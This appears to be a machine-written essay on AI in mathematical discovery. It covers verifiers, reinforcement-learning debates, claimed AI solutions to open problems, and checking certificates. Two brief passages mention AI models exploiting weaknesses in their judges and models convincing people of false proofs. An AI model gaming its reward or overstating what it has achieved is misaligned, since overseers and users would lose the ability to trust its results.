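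This method needs rules that determine exactly who has won and a way to play many practice games quickly. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate 44 million chess games in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many.

Some mathematical problems can be turned into games with equally exact rules. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how DeepMind's AlphaTensor did this for matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers. For small tables, AlphaTensor found methods that were faster than some of the best human-designed ones.

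### What a verifier is worth

A system may also be able to answer a hard question by trying many times. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of being right, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one success, and three thousand have about a 95% chance.

But this hardly helps someone who can't recognise the right answer. Choosing one of the thousand answers at random still succeeds only once in a thousand times. A majority vote doesn't help either, because the right answer will probably appear once or twice, while some common mistake appears much more often. With a reliable verifier, the chance of solving the problem would be 63%. But a verifier that also accepts 1% of wrong answers would pass about ten of them for every right one.

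Researchers measure this kind of potential with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that voting can miss a correct answer that pass@*k* counts. So a high score over many attempts shows what a model could do with a perfect verifier, and a user without one may get far less.

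### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in December 2023, applies this idea to computer programs. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which resemble a puzzle in the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. Players can lay out at most 20 cards without any three forming a set. Mathematicians ask the same question for more features. Eight features give 6,561 possible cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496.

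FunSearch works like this:

1. People write a program that considers the cards one by one and keeps each card unless it completes a set. They leave blank the part that decides the order.
2. A language model sees some of the best earlier versions of that part and writes a new one.
3. An evaluator runs the program, throws it away if it fails, and otherwise records how many cards it kept.
4. The system repeats the last two steps, up to about a million times. It develops several groups of programs separately so that they don't all become alike.

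FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards, which a person could check by hand. Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a set, so the person only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third card isn't in the collection. At one pair a second, this takes about 36 hours. The check doesn't show that 512 is the largest possible number, and the FunSearch paper doesn't claim that it is.

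FunSearch produces programs, so people can sometimes learn from its answers. Mathematicians who read a program it had produced for a related problem noticed a symmetry they hadn't known about. They used this symmetry to narrow the next search, which gave a better result for cap sets in very high dimensions.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite whole programs and uses stronger language models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. DeepMind chose problems whose answers a program can score, so its success rate on problems in general would presumably be lower.

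The language model doesn't learn anything new in either system. Most of its suggestions are useless, but the evaluator keeps the few good ones and the model builds on them. A model trained on human programs can therefore contribute to a discovery that it would almost never make in one attempt.

### Learning from answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the model itself. In the usual method, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the models trained on rewards from such checks.

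A common version scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then gets a score of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight attempts fail in more than 99% of groups.

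DeepMind's AlphaProof combines this kind of training with tree search. It writes formal proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. A language model first translated about a million mathematical problems into tens of millions of Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because the system could still try to prove or refute the mistranslated statements. AlphaProof searches for a proof much as AlphaZero searches for a move. Its network suggests the next step, and Lean works out what is left to prove. When the search finds a complete proof, the network trains on it. For especially hard problems, the system first generates many variations and trains on them.

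At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. The result didn't go beyond what people can do, but nobody had shown AlphaProof how to solve those problems.

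### Whether this training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them better at using the ones they had. Yue and colleagues compared many trained models with the base models they started from, and counted the problems that each solved within *k* attempts. In one experiment they trained a model with seven billion adjustable values on 2,000 mathematical problems and tested it on 821 others:

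| Training steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems than the trained one. Given many attempts at 30 problems from an American competition, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but makes some other solutions harder to find. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions, however, did increase the range of problems it could solve.

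Lucky guesses might explain part of this. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In five of the six clear cases, the base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning, which suggests guessing wasn't the main reason for its success.

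The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues trained models for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argues that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even in a very large number of attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues studied the question in a small artificial world where they knew everything the model had learned. The model first learned to rewrite strings of letters with simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within a length limit. The harder problems needed too many simple steps to fit, so the model had to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

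The base model solved only 17.5% of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of those in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, the model could solve hard problems reliably within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step, and found that the model had learned a set of valid shortcuts. They saw a similar effect when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logical circuits. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can create new methods out of simpler skills, though the artificial task was designed so that such methods would help.

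Tests on released models have mostly supported the sceptics. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty trained models with their base models on mathematics and physics. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the base model had got wrong eight times out of eight. After subtracting problems lost in the same way, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any problem set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang drew more answers or read the solutions. Yang credits the physics gain from a later version of ProRL mainly to finishing in time.

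Yang's models had all learned long reasoning from worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, so they may have had less left to gain. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that reinforcement learning improved results at both one and 32 attempts when applied to a model still in its original training. When the model had first studied worked solutions, reinforcement learning only concentrated its answers. But Yue and colleagues' curves sometimes crossed only after hundreds of attempts, so a comparison at 32 isn't conclusive.

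The same problem affects *KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information and found that the trained model did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. This is a large practical improvement, but it could also have come from using old abilities more reliably. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the opposite, with the base model solving more problems in 64 attempts than the trained one, and calls this decisive evidence that training doesn't expand what a model can solve. But the experiment cost about three dollars and compared only one trained model with its base on one set of mathematical problems.

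The training method also seems to matter. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained by the standard method fell behind its base model at 512 attempts. Another model, whose training only discouraged answers that the verifier reliably rejected, kept a lead that grew with the number of attempts. So at least some of the narrowing comes from the standard method rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

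Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training can't produce an answer if the base model gave it a probability of exactly zero. But language models normally give every possible text a nonzero probability, so in principle this limit rules out almost nothing. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. The practical question is whether a solution is likely enough to appear within a feasible number of attempts.

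For long problems, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can give it a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time, its chance of completing the proof is less than one in 10³⁰, so no computer could find the proof by repeated attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the chance becomes about 37%. Most of the experiments used fairly short problems and small models, so they may underestimate what the same training does for larger systems on long problems.

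Even if Yue and colleagues are right about current training, machines could still solve problems that no person has solved, because the base model's limits differ from human limits. A model could have a very small chance of producing a correct solution to such a problem, and training could raise that chance or repeated attempts could produce the solution.

### Which requirements hold machines back

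A model can surpass its teachers without any verifier by pooling their knowledge, as the chess models trained on weak players did. But AlphaZero, FunSearch and AlphaProof searched for new answers, and each relied on an exact way to tell good ones from bad. AlphaZero used the rules of the game, FunSearch used an evaluator program, and AlphaProof used Lean. Researchers also train models on answers that no program can formally check, but the model may then learn to exploit weaknesses in whatever judges it.

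A verifier isn't enough if the system never produces anything worth accepting. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems the base model almost never solves, and that training longer or on more problems at once doesn't help. One remedy is to start with problems the model sometimes solves and gradually make them harder. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents this as a way to get beyond the base model. Another remedy is to reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that accurate rewards of this kind can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. Partial progress is easy to score in some tasks, but in mathematics nobody may know which half-finished proof is close to succeeding.

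Trying more things at random doesn't seem to be enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model by having it copy its own successful attempts. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid, and it copied the invalid steps that happened to appear in successful solutions. The model did better with reinforcement learning because it also learned from failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common. Even then, the useful shortcuts developed only if earlier training had taught the model to carry out sequences of simple steps. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore proposes testing a model for the component skills of a task before deciding whether reinforcement learning is likely to work.

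Computing power helps most when each attempt already has a reasonable chance of working. If the success rate is one in a million, a million attempts give a good chance of at least one success, but they make no practical difference if the rate is one in 10³⁰.

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes only about one in 23,000 tasks with 1,000 steps. Checking along the way helps a great deal, because the system can repeat a failed step without starting again, as AlphaProof does. Models can also fail because they reach a limit on how much they can write. In Yang's tests, the base models finished between 12% and 65% of their physics solutions when they could write up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 16,000 tokens, they finished more than 80%. On the problems where training had helped most at the shortest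 limit, the base models' success rate rose from 44% to 80% when Yang allowed 64,000 tokens. Much of what looked like a lack of ability was therefore due to the token limit.

Breadth of knowledge is harder to test. In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood and others linked those changes to Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. No paper had connected fish oil with the syndrome. King argues from this case that other discoveries may lie unnoticed in the scientific literature because no human can read all of it. A language model trained on much of that literature has an advantage here. Moradifam notes that the model that refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances used ideas from the distant field of algebraic number theory to solve a problem in geometry.

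These cases suggest that breadth helps, but they don't show how much. Swanson was one person with a good idea of where to look, and mathematicians had long known the number theory that the model used. AlphaZero had no breadth and didn't need any, because everything relevant to chess follows from its rules. But a machine can't work out from first principles what fish oil does to the blood, so it has to learn that from people's papers or from new experiments.

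## Open mathematical problems that AI systems have solved

It is easy to be wrong about whether a human has already solved a problem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Çıtak (2026) recalls the episode in *OpenAI reasoning model disproves 80-year-old Erdős geometry conjecture*, which reports on the company's May 2026 claim. That claim held up.

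### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. The grid gives many more pairs if the unit is a longer distance that occurs in many directions. Nearly every point of a large grid has twelve others at distance 5: four along its own row and column, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances one unit and gives nearly 6*n* pairs. The distance √1105 occurs in 32 directions, which gives nearly 16*n* pairs.

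Using ever longer distances, Erdős reached about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, every large enough set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^(1 + ε) unit pairs. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3).

The unit distance problem was well known. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. In the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon says it would be fair to claim that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, partly to answer people who thought AI's earlier successes showed that all of Erdős's problems were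 trivial. It was solved a month later, which he had not expected.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had refuted the conjecture. The company had been running the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used OpenAI's Codex program to improve the write-up. The proof gives arrangements of *n* points, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs of points are exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number.

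### How the refutation works

The points of a square grid can represent the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian factors. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7*i* or 8 − *i*, depending on the choice, and both lie at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of directions in which such products lie at the same distance from zero. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the distance and the grid have to grow too, which cancels nearly all the gain.

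The model's proof keeps the primes small and changes the number system. Mathematicians can build larger systems by adding the roots of more equations, and a system's degree measures how much they have added. In systems of higher degree, one ordinary prime can split into more factors, and each factor adds another choice. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues needs only one such prime, such as 101. It produces at most *A*^*f* points with at least ½*B*^*f* unit pairs, where *f* grows with the degree, *A* and *B* stay fixed, and *B* is larger than *A*. The number of pairs therefore grows at least as fast as *n* to the power log *B*/log *A*, which is above 1 and stays fixed as *n* grows.

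The numbers in such a system normally become more thinly spread as the degree rises, which would make the count too low. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found that some infinite sequences of number systems avoid this. Their result's consequences for distances in the plane came as a great surprise.

The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 1.014 the same month. Even this improvement matters only for enormous sets, since *n*^0.014 reaches ten only when *n* is about 10⁷¹. According to *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), Tseng had reported an exponent of about 1.0316 by June, with data and code for checking it by machine.

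### Gowers on proofs that need few hints

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon no longer be needed. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

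In the companion paper, he tries to justify the relief. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits, an expert without them could try all 2^*k* possibilities. One version of the measure is therefore 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are known.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint only settles a yes-or-no choice, but it would tell an expert more than one bit because almost everybody believed the conjecture. The second would be something like "generalise Erdős's grid". Will Sawin suggested a third, which is to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that experts would have needed many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related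 question of how few different distances *n* points can have. That proof combined several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

If Gowers is right, AI does best on problems whose solutions need few hints, because it can draw on the literature and try approaches that are unlikely to work. By his formula, making a thousand times as many attempts can replace about ten bits of hints, so more attempts alone won't find a proof that needs a hundred. But nobody has measured the hints for either proof, and Gowers says he is "speculating wildly". He also doesn't expect the limit to protect mathematicians for long. He bets that AI will soon solve many problems that can't be dismissed as easier than they looked.

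### The cycle double cover conjecture

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a well-known conjecture about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the network. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a list of loops that together use each edge exactly twice. In the network of a cube's edges, the borders of the six faces are such a list. The difficult cases are graphs that can't be drawn on a flat surface without edges crossing, because they have no such faces to use.

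*Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician William Tutte as evidence that the problem is at least eighty years old. Most press reports called it fifty years old.

The proof goes like this:

1. It is enough to consider graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point. Mathematicians already knew this.
2. A theorem from the 1970s allows each edge to have a label of three bits, never 000, so that the three labels at every point add up to 000. The addition is bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The labels at one point might be 100, 010 and 110.
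3. The proof replaces each label with a pair of three-bit strings that differ by that label. In the example, the pairs could be {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110}. Each string that appears at the point then appears on exactly two of its edges.
4. If this works everywhere, the edges that carry any given string form separate loops. Every edge carries two strings, so it belongs to exactly two loops.
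5. The two ends of an edge may call for different pairs. Adding the same string to everything at a point changes its pairs without spoiling the pattern, so the task is to choose these shifts so that all the ends agree. This is a system of linear equations.
6. If the system had no solution, some of its equations would add up to 0 = 1. But whenever the left-hand sides cancel, the right-hand sides count certain edges once from each end. The total is even, which means 0 in this arithmetic, so the contradiction can't arise.

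OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is only three pages long, including references, and attributes the proof entirely to the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Two mathematicians soon worked through the argument and rewrote it. Geelen (2026) wrote *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* to clarify the argument to himself, and Oum (2026) wrote *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* for advanced undergraduates. Oum also lists what remains open. The proof sorts the loops into at most eight groups, one for each string, but mathematicians conjecture that five are enough. A stronger conjecture, about drawing graphs on surfaces so that every face has a loop as its border, is still open for graphs in general.

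This result was a proof, and Gowers had found the idea of a proof more disturbing than a counterexample. But the proof fits his measure of difficulty quite well, because it needed only a decades-old theorem, linear algebra and the idea of turning labels into pairs.

### A counterexample that fits in a social media post

On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

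The conjecture is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map moves each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point, and if the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original one completely.

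Alpöge's map has these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

To refute the conjecture, the map must send two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. This map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this requires only arithmetic with fractions. At the second point, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are 0.

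The determinant takes longer to check because it has to be the same at every point. When one multiplies out the map's nine partial derivatives using the determinant formula, everything cancels except −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked both parts in the proof checker Isabelle a day after the announcement. They also extended the example to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The original question in two dimensions is still open, as *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* confirms.

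### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest claim is much harder to assess. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Klainerman reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September 2026. The work reportedly used up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. The solution constructs flows that break down under an outside force, which the official problem statement allows.

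Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were also developing an AI-assisted research programme, whose ideas Buckmaster credits to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says he came under pressure to publish before he and Alpöge had turned the machine's proofs into readable arguments. By his account, when he said he would make the circumstances public if OpenAI released its result as proposed, an OpenAI researcher asked why he would ruin his career. This is one side of the dispute, retold by a critic of OpenAI.

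In mid-October Klainerman still referred to an "announced" solution. He called it technically impressive but thought it reveals little about real fluids, because the flows are extremely complicated and probably so unstable that a slight disturbance would destroy them. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for the prize only when at least two years have passed since publication.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many come with proofs in Lean and that OpenAI warned the rest may contain errors. The manuscripts include a partial result related to the Riemann Hypothesis. A claimed full proof of the hypothesis followed in November.

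Klainerman does not say how many of the October results mathematicians have confirmed or found wrong. He mainly complains that the manuscripts barely explain their central ideas or how they build on earlier work, leaving others to work this out. A specialist who spent one week on each manuscript would need nearly fourteen years to read them all.

### Successes and attempts

Companies that announce these solutions rarely reveal how often their systems failed. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

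Readers can't work out a model's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried. A company could announce ten solutions after trying 500 problems, a 2% success rate, or after trying only twelve. At up to $2,000 a problem, the 500 attempts could cost $1 million and the twelve $24,000. Readers who see only the ten solutions will probably overestimate the chance that the model solves the next problem. This selection effect doesn't make any of the ten proofs less correct, and one correct proof is enough to show that a machine can solve a problem nobody had solved.

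Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to avoid the selection effect by fixing the list of problems in advance. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, used 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, such as the primes. Each conjecture was stated in Lean, and a model succeeded if it proved or disproved that statement. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%. Other models settled between 22% and 26%. On a random sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%.

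The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points each time spending increased tenfold. If this continued, going from 44% to 64% would require raising the spending limit from $200 to $20,000 per conjecture. Giving the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers made no difference to their results, which is surprising given how much others credit AI's knowledge of the literature. Perhaps these conjectures rarely require such knowledge, or the models already had enough of it.

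But probably few people had tried to solve these conjectures. The team that assembled them had used a language model to pick interesting problems that were not famous. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Some of the Lean statements may also fail to match the original conjectures, and faulty statements tend to be easier to settle.

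The rate seems to be much lower on problems that have attracted more attention. In a fixed-budget run of Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, AI solved two of 68 problems, about 3%. Neither figure measures the chance of solving a famous conjecture, but both indicate a model's reliability better than a list of its successes does.

In the companion paper, the American number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood warns that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. She thinks that in many cases it will be easier for a model to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

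### From "nobody had" to "nobody could"

A problem that has been open for eighty years may be beyond human ability, or people may have missed the solution by chance. Bloom explains how they could have missed the unit distance counterexample. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough number theory to see that existing theorems would complete the proof. Each of these was unlikely, and the combination was much less likely.

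Sawin adds that even an expert might have given up, because the natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system, and every such system gives Erdős's old bound again. Nothing in that result suggests that a sequence of different systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general kind. He thought of letting the degree of the number systems increase, but found the idea "very scary" because such calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail.

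Wood believes that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had started looking for one a month earlier and had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's solution. She may well be right, but they would have started with Gowers's first hint, which was to look for a counterexample. She admits that without the model's claim they would have had no particular reason to try.

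A problem's reputation for difficulty can also help keep it unsolved, because experts and students may spend less time on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, makes this point about the cycle double cover conjecture in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). The proof relies on a theorem that had been available for over forty years. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a 2017 online remark that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

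Sawin also went further than the model did on unit distances, simplifying the proof and finding an explicit exponent. This shows that mathematicians understand the construction and can improve it. It is weaker evidence that they could have discovered it, because improving a known idea is usually easier than coming up with one.

Humans seem to have been capable of solving these problems, though they had not done so. Alon's testimony is some evidence against this, since he says that many excellent researchers tried the unit distance problem and failed. If the solution is correct, Navier–Stokes is the best candidate for a problem that humans could not in practice have solved without computers. Klainerman writes that before computers could help, he would have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to construct such a solution by hand.

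### Who gets the credit

OpenAI published the full instructions it had given the model for the cycle double cover conjecture, so readers can see how much people contributed. *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* allows up to 64 agents to work at once. It tells the model to start with many different approaches, to keep most agents from knowing which one is currently favoured, and to have some agents look for flaws in every proposed proof. It also tells the model not to search for an existing solution and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* says the model finished in just under an hour.

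The instructions contain good advice on organising research but no outline of the proof. However, they tell the model to assume that the conjecture is true and has a complete proof. By Gowers's measure this is a one-bit hint, and it saved the model from spending time on counterexamples. It seems fair to credit the model with the proof, and the people with choosing the problem and organising the search.

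In most cases, it is harder to judge how much the AI contributed. Adamczewski points out that the users behind announced results are often good mathematicians who don't publish their exchanges with the model, so readers can't tell whether or how much they steered it. For the Jacobian counterexample, Ramos and colleagues record that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map, but these credits don't show who had which idea.

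The people whose earlier work the model used also have a claim to credit. Bloom praised the cycle double cover proof but criticised its lack of citations, and Wood raises the same problem with the unit distance proof. Colleagues assume that a person who leaves out closely related work didn't know of it and had the idea independently, but they can't assume this about a model trained on much of the literature. Victor Wang, another contributor to the companion paper, asks whether Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, whose papers on number systems the model probably drew on, ever expected an AI company to get headlines and perhaps money from their work.

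Some mathematicians have started to credit individual ideas in their papers to AI systems. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applies similar number systems to another question in geometry. It says that the one idea that improved its main exponent from 4/5 to the best possible value of 2/3 was "entirely due to GPT-5.6 Pro".

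## How people can check an answer they could not find

Anyone who remembers long multiplication can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051 in under a minute. Finding the factors of 8,051 usually takes longer. A person who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions, because 83 is the twenty-third prime. A shortcut is to notice that 8,051 equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A person who would never have noticed this can still check someone else's factors by multiplying them.

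As numbers get larger, finding their factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them. If both factors are primes of 100 digits, a person can still check them by hand in an afternoon, but trying the primes in order would take more than 10⁹⁶ divisions. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors as quickly as a person can check them.

### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that comes with an answer and lets other people confirm it by a short, fixed procedure. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. The 512 cards that FunSearch found and the points that refute the Jacobian conjecture are also certificates. The checker doesn't need to know where a certificate came from or trust whoever produced it. Even if the factors came from an unreliable language model, multiplying them would still show that 8,051 is not prime.

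A certificate that a number *is* prime is less obvious, because the claim is that no factors exist. Vaughan Pratt found one in 1975. It uses the fact that a number *p* is prime if the powers of some starting number, when divided by *p*, leave every remainder from 1 to *p* − 1. For example, dividing the successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. For a large *p*, the checker can test a few powers instead of listing every remainder. These tests show whether the remainders start repeating too early, and the prime factors of *p* − 1 determine which powers to test. The certificate consists of the starting number and those factors, along with certificates that the factors are prime.

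Many other claims that something doesn't exist have no known short certificate, including the one established by the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. Computer scientists have found ways to check some claims of this kind by reading less, if the checker accepts a tiny chance of error.

### Freivalds's random test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check the product of two tables of numbers. Suppose table A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and table B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A machine claims that the rows are (19, 22) and (43, 51). The test goes like this:

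1. The checker tosses a coin for each column to choose 0 or 1. Suppose the result is the list (1, 1).
2. Combining each row of B with this list gives 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15.
3. Combining each row of A with those two results gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
4. Combining each row of the claimed product with the original list gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 51 = 94.

If the claimed product were right, the last two steps would agree. They don't, so the product is wrong. The list (1, 0) would not have revealed the mistake, because its 0 leaves the second column out of the check.

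The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If an entry is wrong, choosing 0 or 1 for its column gives different results for its row, so at least one of the two choices reveals the mistake, however the other coins land. Twenty rounds with fresh coins reduce the chance of missing a mistake to less than one in a million. For tables with a thousand rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications and twenty rounds of the test take about 60 million.

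This is a much stronger guarantee than a good track record. KataGo's record was weak evidence of how well it would play in kinds of positions it had rarely met, but Freivalds's test works equally well on every pair of tables, even if an opponent chose the mistake. The only condition is that the opponent can't predict the coin flips. Someone who knew the list would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column without being caught.

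### What a weak verifier can learn by asking questions

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier can catch a lie, such as the claim that the formula "*x* or *y*" is true for all four combinations of true and false, when it is true for only three.

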